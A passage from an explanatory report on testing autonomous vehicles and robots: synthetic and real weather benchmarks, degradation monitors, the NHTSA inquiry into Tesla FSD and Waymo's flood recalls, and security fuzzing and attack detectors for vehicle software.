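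The small space limits these tests, because a 30-metre room is too short to check whether a car recognises a pedestrian 60 metres away. Artificial rain can also be unrealistic. In one Japanese chamber, most lidars registered the sprinkler water as falling vertical cylinders, which no vehicle will meet on a road. Outdoor sprinklers give more room, but the rain gets lighter as the water is spread over a larger area. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) reports a setup that could cover up to 112 metres of track with rain of 10 millimetres per hour, but only 28 metres with rain of 50 millimetres per hour.

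Altering clear recordings is much cheaper. The method became popular through ImageNet-C, a 2019 collection in which Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, snow and blur, to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. In 2023, nuScenes-C applied the idea to camera and lidar recordings from cars, and Robo3D applied it to lidar data. The altered recording differs from the original only in the corruption, so any change in the results comes from the corruption. But a recording doesn't respond to the vehicle's decisions, so it can't show what would have happened if the vehicle had braked.

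In a full simulation such as CARLA, a free driving simulator that many research groups use, the simulated vehicle follows its software's commands. Panwar and colleagues used CARLA to make 666 scenes of 20 seconds each, half by day and half by night. Each scene has a clear version and three foggy versions, with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres.

### Scoring detection

The usual score for a detector is average precision, which combines precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that it finds. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the object's true outline enough, often by at least half of the total area the two cover. To calculate average precision in its simplest form, we list the detections from most to least confident and record the precision so far each time the list reaches a newly found object. We then count zero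 for each missed object and take the mean over all the real objects.

Suppose a scene contains four pedestrians. In clear air the robot's detector makes five detections, and only the third is wrong. The precision at each correct detection is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, so the average precision is 0.89. In fog it makes three detections, of which the second is wrong, and misses two pedestrians. The values are now 1 and 2/3, plus 0 for each missed pedestrian, so the average precision is 0.42. The detector therefore keeps 0.42/0.89, or 47%, of its clear-weather performance. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they take the average, and most calculate average precision for each class of object and report the mean over the classes.

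The results that Panwar and colleagues report for their simulated fog show how much depends on training:

| Detector | Clear | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, trained on clear images | 0.692 | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| The same camera detector, after software removes some fog | – | 0.627 | 0.557 | 0.438 |
| Camera, trained on fog of the same density | – | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |
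| Lidar, trained on a mixture of densities | – | 0.916 | 0.892 | 0.758 |
| Camera and lidar combined, trained on the same mixture | – | 0.908 | 0.857 | 0.724 |

In the densest fog, the camera detector trained only on clear images kept 39% of its clear-weather score. Most of the loss came from missed vehicles. The detector's recall dropped from 0.623 to 0.253, while its precision fell much less, from 0.808 to 0.689.

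The camera and lidar rows aren't comparable because the camera detectors had to draw 2D boxes around vehicles up to 100 metres away, while the lidar and combined detectors had to place 3D boxes within 40 metres. For those two rows, Panwar and colleagues picked the stage of training that did best on each test set, which somewhat inflates the scores. Adding radar to a combined detector raised its score by about one percentage point at every density. The gain is small given that the simulated fog did not affect the radar, and extra training of the radar version may account for part of it.

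Training on fog almost removed the camera's loss, but the same software generated the fog for both training and testing. Panwar and colleagues say anyone using their data should check the results against real measurements. A partial safeguard is to test at severities the system has not trained on, as *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) does in some of its tests. The data also has no labelled pedestrians or cyclists, so the scores leave out the people a delivery robot most needs to recognise.

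Results on nuScenes-C look much better. The lighter version of *DepthFusion* (2025), a detector that combines camera and lidar, averaged 63.1% mean average precision over all the corruptions, 6.7 points below its score on clean data. It lost less than 3 points in the weather corruptions. That figure combines several kinds of weather and doesn't refer to any particular visibility, so we can't conclude from it that a vehicle would lose only 3 points in fog.

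### What an average can hide

Suppose the delivery robot keeps 97% of its clear-weather performance in drizzle, 96% in snow, 95% in light fog, 92% in glare and 20% in freezing fog. The mean is 80%, which might look good enough for release, but the robot would miss most pedestrians in freezing fog. Weighting each condition by how often it occurs hides the problem further. If freezing fog makes up 1% of the bad weather and the other four conditions share the rest equally, the mean rises to 94%.

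Averaging over severities has the same effect within one kind of weather. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) reports one mean over all five severities, as is usual for KITTI-C, a related benchmark. If Panwar and colleagues had done this, they would have reported that their camera detector trained in clear weather kept 62% of its performance in fog, although it kept only 39% at 50 metres' visibility.

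*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) also reports each model's worst score over 15 corruptions. Models with a good average usually had a good worst score too, so an average may be enough for choosing between models. Deciding whether a particular robot can go out on a given day requires its score for that day's weather, not just an average, and a minimum score below which it stays in.

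A team can't easily shorten the list of conditions either, because a model that does well in one may do poorly in another. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, checked whether the tested models ranked in the same order under different corruptions. Of 253 pairs of corruptions, only one had a correlation above 0.9, and seven more had correlations between 0.8 and 0.9.

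### Whether synthetic weather predicts real weather

Agnihotri and colleagues tested this with models trained on clear images to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They ran each model on images with the 15 corruptions added by software, at the middle severity, and on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Then they checked whether the models that did well on one set also did well on the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

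Averaged over all the corruptions, the correlation was 0.759. The correlation was higher for snow (0.867), but artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.349). The brightness corruption, which only makes images lighter, was an even worse predictor of performance at night (0.270). Oddly, artificial frost, which lays a picture of frost over the scene, predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than artificial fog did.

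Agnihotri and colleagues' own results for fog and darkness contradict their conclusion from the overall figure that software corruption is a reliable substitute for collecting images in real bad weather. Squaring the fog correlation gives 0.12, so scores in artificial fog account for only about 12% of the variation between models' scores in real fog. A company that used artificial-fog scores to choose a pedestrian detector for a foggy town could easily pick the wrong one.

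One likely reason is that ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts such filters with physical simulations, in which fog thickens with depth. Real fog leaves a nearby kerb clear and hides the far end of the street, but a filter can cover both equally. The real images may also be part of the reason. ACDC has only about 1,000 fog images, and nobody measured how dense the fog was, so the artificial and real fog may have differed in strength. More realistic physics might raise the correlation, though it's impossible to tell from this study by how much.

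Artificial fog can understate the loss in real fog even when scores in the two are perfectly correlated. If every model lost 10 points in artificial fog and 40 in real fog, the correlation would be 1, but a tester who relied on the artificial fog would underestimate the loss by 30 points. Correlation helps a team rank detectors, but to set a safety limit the team has to know the actual size of the loss, which requires some tests in real fog.

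*CrowdCC* adjusted its artificial rain and snow until certain image statistics fell within the range of real photographs, but it says this does not test whether the models' rankings carry over to real weather. *Worsening Perception* (2021) argues that simulated weather need not look real, as long as it changes perception by a realistic amount.

Fog-removal experiments by Panwar and colleagues support this view. A neural network adapted to their data reproduced the clear images far more faithfully than a simple method from 2009, yet detectors did no better on its output than on the older method's. The older method boosts contrast and produces unnatural pictures, but the stronger edges apparently help detectors.

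### Why the tester has to measure the weather

Chambers and sprinklers also produce conditions that differ from their labels. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from two European facilities. At the German test site CARISSMA, a setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced an average of 31.2. At the French fog and rain chamber, the same setting produced about 39. If a robot passes at CARISSMA's 50 setting, the test supports an ODD rain limit of only about 31 millimetres per hour, not 50.

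Rain also varies over a few metres. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared possible paths through the area for a lidar test. Rain along the two best paths was equivalent to real rain of 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres per hour. Moving a target sideways by about a metre could therefore change the result even if the lidar and the setting stayed the same.

Drop size also affects lidar returns. In an earlier experiment that Xia and colleagues discuss, returns from a target decreased as artificial rain became heavier, then partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 millimetres per hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to different nozzles, which had changed the size and spread of the drops. Without a record of the nozzles, a reader might conclude that the heavier rain itself had improved the returns.

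Words such as "dense fog" are also unreliable, because meteorologists speak of fog when visibility is below 1,000 metres, while a French road standard sets the limit at 400. A useful record gives visibility in metres, or rainfall in millimetres per hour, measured near the path between the sensor and the target during the test. For rain, it should also include drop size and wind, as *REHEARSE-3D* does.

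### From missed detections to bad driving

All the scores so far measure perception, but a vehicle can miss a parked van on the far side of the road without driving any worse. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) therefore compared detection and steering errors on recordings with how a real car behaved in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used 41 types of camera image corruption and 31 types of lidar data corruption, including rain, snow, fog and glare. They first applied these to recordings, then checked whether the car's computers could apply them quickly enough, and finally altered the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself along a public street with a 30 km/h limit.

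Results from the recordings poorly predicted how the car drove. Some camera corruptions caused only small average steering errors on the recordings but led to unstable steering, lane departures or collisions on the street. Others caused large errors on the recordings but had little visible effect on the car. With lidar, the software lost detections fairly consistently, but these losses only weakly predicted driving failures.

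Suppose, for example, that fog makes a robot's heading wrong by one degree on average. If the errors alternate between left and right, they nearly cancel, but if they all point left, the robot is 35 centimetres off its line after 20 metres and takes its next camera image from there. A test on a recording would measure the same average error in both cases, and the recording doesn't contain that next image.

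Lambertenghi and colleagues tested one car on one street, and their camera system was a fairly simple steering network based on a design from 2016. More recent systems might recover better from small errors. The experiment is still a good reason to include complete drives in weather tests and to keep corruptions even if they look mild on recordings.

Simulated drives can cover more routes. *WZPlanner* (2026), a study of driving through roadworks, runs 76 scenarios in the CARLA simulator on a clear day, at foggy dusk and on a stormy night, for a total of 228 routes per driving system. Because the scenarios stay the same, differences in the results come from the weather and the light, but this design can't separate the effect of fog from that of dusk.

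The usual driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. A car that completes 80% of a route with a factor of 0.6 scores 48. *WZPlanner* counts runs that ended in a crash or a blocked road and repeats a run only if the simulator itself failed, so a system can't improve its average by crashing early. It also reports each system's success rate, and the system with the best driving score did not have the highest success rate.

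Both measures reward finishing the route, so a car that stops safely because the fog is too dense scores lower than one that continues at full speed and happens to hit nothing.

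## Testing whether a system notices that its sensors are failing

A car that slows down or pulls over in dense fog has coped with the fog, even if its makers never tested it at that density. To do this, it needs a degradation monitor, software that estimates whether the sensors are still good enough for what the vehicle is doing. If they aren't, the monitor triggers a warning, a lower speed or a stop. It doesn't have to identify the cause, which makes it valuable in conditions nobody listed. The delivery robot should slow down whenever it can't recognise pedestrians far enough ahead, whether because of ice, dust or a sticker on the lens.

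The monitor can itself fail, so testers have to check how often it misses a degradation, how often it raises a false alarm, how early it warns, and what the vehicle does after the warning.

### How much time a warning leaves

The delivery robot's stopping formula also applies to a car. If the car can detect obstacles only within a distance D, has a delay t before braking and decelerates at a, solving the formula for speed gives the highest safe speed:

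v = a·(√(t² + 2D/a) − t)

Suppose fog limits detection to 50 metres, the delay is 1.5 seconds and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The formula gives a maximum speed of about 17 metres per second (62 km/h) for stopping within that distance. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car travels 30 metres before braking and another 33 while braking, so it needs 63 metres to stop. If a stationary van appears 50 metres ahead, the car hits it at about 46 km/h.

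The delay includes the time the software takes to recognise the danger and, if a person has to act, that person's reaction time. One more second of delay lowers the safe speed from 62 to 49 km/h.

A correct warning can therefore come too late. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 63 metres to stop, including the 1.5 seconds the driver takes to react. It would cover that distance in 3.2 seconds without braking, so the driver needs a warning at least 3.2 seconds before the car would reach the van. Many scoring schemes count a warning one second before impact as a successful detection, even though it doesn't prevent the crash.

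Slowing down takes time as well. Suppose a car enters a fog bank at 108 km/h, its monitor needs two seconds to detect the fog, and the car then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, because of the traffic behind. It travels about 160 metres into the fog before it slows to 62 km/h.

### Missed degradations and false alarms

Before counting misses, testers need to decide what counts as degraded. A test oracle that compares the vehicle's detection distance with its stopping distance is better than one based on the type of weather, because the same fog affects cars differently depending on their speed. In fog that limits detection to 50 metres, a car travelling at 15 metres per second is still within its limits because it can stop in 41 metres, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second cannot stop within 50.

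Suppose testers replay 10,000 minutes of driving, and in 100 of them visibility is too poor for the car's speed. The monitor flags 90 of those minutes (90%) and 198 of the 9,900 good ones (2%). Even with that low false alarm rate, 69% of its alarms are false, because good visibility is so much more common. A driver who gets about two false alarms for every real one may well stop paying attention to them.

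Many monitors calculate a score and raise an alarm when it passes a cutoff. Raising the cutoff might reduce false alarms from 198 to 50 but increase missed degradations from 10 to 30. A maker that publishes only the drop in false alarms can present the change as an improvement, so testers need both counts at the same cutoff.

Carmakers have a reason to reduce false alarms, since unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. On 2 July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In a letter to Tesla dated the same day, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked what changes Tesla had made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether these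 had caused the system to miss more real hazards.

Sensor degradation that hides objects is hard to detect from inside the vehicle because a camera that fails to show a pedestrian can produce the same output as one facing an empty street. The detector's confidence doesn't necessarily help. In the densest fog that Panwar and colleagues simulated, their camera detector found far fewer vehicles, but most of its detections were still correct, so a monitor that checked only those detections might have found little wrong. A second type of sensor gives the monitor something to compare with the camera's output. If the radar detects a van and the camera doesn't, the monitor can raise an alarm, though it still has to work out which sensor is wrong.

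A few successful tests don't establish a low miss rate. To claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of degradations, testers need 59 independent successes in a row. To claim that it misses fewer than 1%, they need 299.

NHTSA's letter is a useful checklist for testing warning time. The regulator asked Tesla how long its system takes to recognise an obscurity once it comes into view, then to issue an alert, and then to disengage and hand control back to the driver. It also asked what braking or steering the car performs at or before disengagement, and which conditions the system can't recognise at all. A tester who measures only the total delay can tell that a warning was late but not which part of the software to fix.

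### The inquiry into Tesla's driver assistance

NHTSA sent the letter as part of an inquiry into Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system. The car steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise and take over when necessary. A late alert therefore leaves the driver less time to react.

FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began moving away from a combination of cameras and radar in mid-2021, then developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

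NHTSA opened the inquiry on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). It had identified four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian. At that stage, the regulator was asking broadly whether FSD's controls reacted properly to poor visibility.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The inquiry had grown to cover 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes. The stated problem was now specifically that the degradation monitor failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

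NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the regulator had reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

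Tesla started work on an updated monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This doesn't mean it would have prevented those three, and it implies that the other six would have happened anyway. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA's concerns cover both the original monitor and the updated one.

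There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for some periods. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for every crash in poor visibility in which FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash began. Under this definition, a crash still counts if the system hands over to the driver two seconds before impact. Testers can use the same rule when they score simulated drives.

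In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. In the same letter, NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any studies of how this affected drivers. Replaying camera recordings would give the same detection results before and after such a change, even if drivers took a second longer to respond. Measuring that delay requires a test with people in the driver's seat, preferably in a simulator and with some of them distracted.

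Tesla says publicly that its cameras can handle these conditions. According to NHTSA, the company said on an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. When someone said that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk replied in a post, quoted in NHTSA's letter, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

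Better handling of glare would be an improvement, but it wouldn't necessarily help in fog or dust, where much of the light from the vehicle ahead never reaches the camera. NHTSA asked Tesla to provide its tests of photon counting, assess whether photon counting would have helped in each crash, and say whether Tesla had adjusted the monitor's cutoffs because of it. Those answers would be much better evidence than either side's summary.

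Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the inquiry as an engineering analysis. NHTSA's letter refers to an "alleged defect", and opening and upgrading the inquiry does not mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective.

### A car that detected the water and drove on

A Waymo driverless taxi had a different problem on 20 April 2026. The car, with nobody inside, came to a flooded stretch of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into a creek, according to The Next Web.

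Slowing down is a sensible response to fog because it shortens the stopping distance, but it does not remove the danger of deep water. The car needed to stop before the flood or take another route. A better water detector would not have helped unless the planning software also changed its response.

The word "potentially" matters because the car had to act without knowing the depth. If driving into deep water is 200 times as bad as stopping, the car should stop whenever it estimates the chance of deep water at more than 1 in 200. A planner that stops only when that chance exceeds 50% will drive into many floods that its sensors have correctly flagged.

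Waymo decided on 24 April to recall the software in 3,791 vehicles. It had already restricted the service on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. These limits narrow the ODD, which makes a car less likely to meet a flood but doesn't change how it responds to one. If the limits prevented nine in ten encounters with floods, a tenth of the incidents would remain.

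A month later, on 20 May, flooding stranded several Waymo cars in Atlanta. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding had begun before any flash flood advisory, and that official alerts were only one of its inputs. The company did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

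Waymo described the response in Atlanta more favourably, saying in a statement that an unoccupied car "encountered a flooded road and stopped" (Quartz, 2026). However, a passenger told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park. Waymo said one car needed recovery and the water had held up "a handful" of others, the newspaper reported when the service resumed a week later (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

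Heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November, and one Waymo car temporarily blocked traffic at a flooded junction while another sat disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. A rule that only tells the car to stop for water could easily cause a similar obstruction, so the expected result in a test also has to specify where the car stops and whether it leaves room for an ambulance.

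The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). In late November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still described only the weather limits and the additional safeguards that Waymo had said it was working on. By then, Waymo had suspended its Bay Area service again, this time before the storms arrived.

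The software remedy for Waymo's June 2026 recall over motorway construction zones treats detection and response separately. According to the company's filing with NHTSA (2026), the update improves recognition of the zones, changes their priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Testers can check each change individually.

### What an incident can establish

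One well-documented crash is enough to show that a failure exists. For software, it can also show that the failure is widespread, because every car with the same version has the same flaw. Waymo reported that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, though only a few had driven into water.

Incident counts don't give a failure rate. Dividing 3.2 million Teslas by nine crashes gives one crash per 356,000 cars, but this figure is almost meaningless because some of those cars may hardly ever use FSD and most driving is in good visibility. A useful rate would be crashes per kilometre driven with FSD in fog, glare or dust. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but those totals don't separate driving in fog from driving in sunshine. Waymo's statement in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) gives a figure of more than half a million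 trips a week, but not how often the cars met deep water.

Even if their rate is unknown, the incidents can supply new test cases. Each incident should lead to one test of whether the system detects the hazard, one of how it responds, and one with a harmless lookalike, so that engineers don't fix a missed hazard by making the vehicle stop unnecessarily.

| Incident | Detection | Response | Harmless lookalike |
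|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust | Visibility worsens until the camera loses the vehicle ahead | A distracted driver has to brake after the alert | Thin haze in which the camera still finds the vehicle |
| Waymo in San Antonio | Standing water of several depths on a fast road | The planner receives a report of possible deep water and must stop the car before it | A wet, shiny road |
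| Waymo in Atlanta | A flood with no rain and no official alert | The nearest place to pull over is flooded too | A dry car park after a storm |
| Waymo in San Francisco | Water at a junction | The car must stop without blocking the junction | A shallow puddle that other cars are crossing safely |

In the response tests, engineers can send the planner an artificial message that deep water lies ahead. They don't need to flood a road, and an error in the water detector can't affect the result. They also need some complete drives, because real sensors may produce the message later or with less certainty.

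The team should first run each new test on the software version that failed. If that version passes, the test has left out something that mattered, such as the angle of the sun or the speed of the vehicle ahead. Once the old version fails as it did on the road, the team can vary the speed, visibility and water depth to find where the failure begins. It should withhold some of these variations from the engineers who write the fix. Langford's truck controller improved far more on the pattern used to tune it than on others, so a test on the original incident alone could be misleading. The team then adds the finished tests to the suite it repeats after software updates.

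Collecting such cases from crashes is slow, and ordinary driving logs contain many more. If a car usually detects a parked van at 80 metres but once detects it only at 20, its perception was probably degraded just before, whether or not the monitor raised an alarm. The team can search the logs for late detections like this, rule out those in which a bend or a lorry hid the object, and count how many of the rest the monitor flagged. If it flagged 150 out of 200, it missed a quarter of them. The count leaves out objects that the car never detected, so the true share of misses may be higher.

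## Testing against security attacks that nobody has seen

A team can turn last month's flood into a test case, but no test suite can contain a specific unknown attack, because a tester has to know about an attack to write a test for it.

Testers can still prepare for an attack that nobody has seen. They can search for the flaws it would exploit, check whether attack detectors respond to kinds of attack that weren't used to develop them, and measure how much harm an attacker could do after taking over one component.

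### Searching for flaws first

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for misbehaviour. Fuzzing resembles the searches for unlisted weather conditions, but its inputs can also include commands, settings and network messages. A fuzzer for ordinary software might alter an image file until the image viewer crashes. A crash is easy to recognise, so nobody has to work out the right output beforehand.

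A vehicle can misbehave without any software crash, for example when valid commands steer it into a wall, so vehicle fuzzers use physical behaviour as their test oracle. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, gives the example of a restaurant robot that must not crash into people or exceed 0.8 metres per second. A fuzzer can check both rules after any input, including one the designers never imagined.

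Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *DriveFuzz*, built a fuzzer of this kind for driverless cars. It works in four steps:

1. **Set up a drive.** The fuzzer picks two points on a map in the CARLA simulator and tells the driving software to get from one to the other.
2. **Change the surroundings.** It adds or alters other vehicles, pedestrians, slippery patches and weather.
3. **Watch the car.** It looks for collisions, traffic violations and a car that stops moving altogether.
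4. **Score the driving.** If the car makes none of these mistakes, the fuzzer rates how recklessly it drove, for example by how hard it accelerated. It then varies the scenarios that produced the worst driving.

DriveFuzz found 17 new flaws in Autoware, an open-source driving system, 13 in the CARLA simulator's own driving software and 3 in the simulator itself. Because the simulator can also be at fault, a tester has to check that the car caused a simulated crash before asking engineers to fix the car. Kim and colleagues argue that an attacker could exploit the driving flaws by controlling ordinary things around the car, such as a nearby vehicle, without breaking into the car itself.

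Other fuzzers define misbehaviour differently. *RVFuzzer* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) looks for settings that make a drone or ground robot lose stable control. *PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues) uses 56 rules, written as logical formulas with time limits, and favours inputs that bring the vehicle closer to breaking one. *ConTest* uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that control engineers choose so that it falls as a vehicle settles into stable motion. If it keeps rising, the vehicle is probably becoming unstable.

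In *ADGFUZZ*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 207 past logic defects in ArduPilot, a popular open-source control program for drones and ground robots. Developers had fixed 58 of them by correcting a line that calculates a value. The team's fuzzer uses the source code to work out which settings, commands and sensor readings probably feed into such lines, partly by matching names, and varies those inputs together.

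| Fuzzer | What counts as misbehaviour | Software tested | Previously unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVFuzzer | Unstable control | Two control programs for robotic vehicles | 87 |
| PGFUZZ | Breaking one of 56 rules | ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi | 156 |
| DriveFuzz | A collision, a traffic violation or a stuck car | Autoware and CARLA's driving software | 30 |
| ConTest | Motion that does not settle | ArduPilot and PX4 | 58 |
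| ADGFUZZ | A fall to the ground, a wrong route or a software crash | ArduPilot | 78 |

The tools can't be ranked by these totals, because the teams tested different software and may have counted flaws differently. Confirmation by the software's developers is firmer evidence. Developers acknowledged 106 of the 156 flaws that PGFUZZ found, but when Wang and colleagues published their results, only 16 of the 87 flaws they found (including 9 that were already known) were due to be fixed.

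Wang and colleagues made a more informative comparison within one study. In 24 hours, their full fuzzer found 60 flaws in ArduPilot's copter software, while a version that chose inputs at random found 34.

They describe an older ArduPilot flaw that strong wind alone can trigger. The drone's software follows an imaginary point that moves along the planned route, and it marks a waypoint as reached when the point reaches it. The code kept the point moving at 10% or more of its normal speed, even when wind held the drone back. If the normal speed is 10 metres per second, for example, the point gets at least 300 metres ahead of a stationary drone in five minutes. The software then reports that the mission is complete, although the drone never flew it. A wind test that only checks for crashes would miss this flaw, and so would a software test in calm air.

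Every oracle in the table also misses flaws that don't affect the vehicle's motion or stop its software. A delivery robot that secretly sends pictures of customers' front doors to a stranger would pass, because it still drives well. The oracles can also report a failure when the software has followed its instructions correctly. Wang and colleagues excluded such cases, including ones in which a very low limit on motor power left a drone unable to stay in the air.

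Most of this work takes place in simulation. *IMUFUZZER* (2025) used simulated flights and the characteristics of six real sensors to find 23 attacks that interfere with a drone's motion sensor. It then checked in experiments with physical drones that such attacks were feasible. *FuzzSense* (Roberts, Teply and colleagues, 2025) combined several fuzzers to vary the traffic scene and the sensor data at the same time, and found vulnerabilities in a newer version of Autoware.

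Language models can make existing fuzzers more productive. In *SaFliTe*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a language model to three test generators for drones. The generators became 234.5%, 33.3% and 17.8% better at producing tests that caused safety violations. The largest gain means more than three times as many failing tests, though many of them may expose the same flaw. Attackers can also use such tools on any software they can obtain, so a maker that used to fuzz its software once a year now has more reason to do it before every release.

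### What a hacking contest found

Hacking contests show that many flaws remain in products already on sale. At Pwn2Own Automotive, security researchers compete for prize money by trying to break into vehicle equipment within a time limit. In three days in January 2026, they earned $1,047,000 for 76 unique zero-days (previously unknown flaws), an average of about $13,800 each (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*).

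The targets in *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (Zero Day Initiative, 2025) were mainly infotainment units (the screens that handle music, maps and calls) and chargers for electric cars, although Tesla had its own category. All 13 attempts on the last day were against infotainment units or chargers. The 76 flaws are therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could take over a car's steering. A flaw in an infotainment unit endangers passengers only if the unit can influence the driving computer, which testers have to check separately.

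Seven of those 13 attempts used at least one flaw that somebody else had already found. The first day produced 37 unique zero-days from 30 entries (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026), or about 1.2 per attempt. Childs gives a total of 66 after two days, which leaves 10 for the last day, or about 0.8 per attempt. A random draw decides the order, so the strongest teams didn't simply go first. Part of the drop probably came from later contestants bringing flaws that earlier ones had already used, though the mix of products may also have differed between days.

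### Estimating what the search missed

The overlap between separate searches can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search the delivery robot's software separately. The first finds 60 flaws and the second finds 50, with 20 in common. The second team has found a third of the flaws that the first team found, so we might guess that it has found a third of all flaws, which would make the total 150. The two teams have found 90 between them, so 60 would remain undiscovered.

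Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, but the method suits flaws less well. The estimate is too low if both teams pick out the easy flaws, because their findings overlap more than they would by chance, and too high if the teams look in different places. Only 8 of the 87 flaws that ADGFUZZ found matched PGFUZZ's published bug reports. Wang and colleagues explain that PGFUZZ relies on documented rules and misses many errors in undocumented calculations. An estimate based on those 8 matches would be far too high.

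The Good–Turing estimate needs only one search. The team runs n inputs, sorts the resulting behaviours into types, and counts the types that appeared exactly once. If there are f such types, the chance that the next input shows a new type is about f/n. For example, if a million inputs produced 12 such types, the chance is about 0.0012%.

This works because the next input is in much the same position as any one of the million would be if we had left it out. Only 12 of the million showed something that none of the others did, so the next input has about a 12 in a million chance of showing something new.

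The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts behaviours. If the team records only "crashed" and "did not crash", it will soon have seen both many times, and the estimate will be zero even though the robot can still crash in new ways. A new behaviour can also be harmless.

More importantly, the estimate assumes that the next input comes from the same random source as the first million. This is roughly true if the maker continues the same random test, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and may need only a single input after reading the source code.

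Even an attacker who guesses at random can keep trying until a new behaviour appears. At a rate of 12 in a million, that takes about 83,000 inputs on average. If each input is a one-minute simulated drive, the attacker needs 58 days on one computer or 14 hours on 100. A fuzzer that uses feedback also breaks the assumption, because it chooses inputs based on earlier results. The team can still use the estimate to decide whether more of the same fuzzing is worthwhile, but shouldn't present 0.0012% as the probability of a successful attack.

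### Withholding attacks from a detector's makers

No search will find every flaw, so makers also install attack detectors, which look for signs of manipulation in sensor data or in the vehicle's behaviour. Many detectors learn from examples of attacks and may learn to recognise only those examples.

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested a detector against three kinds of attack on a simulated car's cameras: blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that make software detect objects that aren't there. The attacks were highly effective. On a 1,130-metre route, continuous blur cut the driving score of one system, Transfuser, from 100 to 0.13. Blurring one frame in eleven still cut it to 36.

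The detector compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and compares each set of images with the previous set. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. The test samples came from a different route from the training samples, but the training data included all three kinds of attack. The result therefore shows that the detector can recognise these attacks on a new route, but not whether it would recognise a kind of attack it was not trained on.

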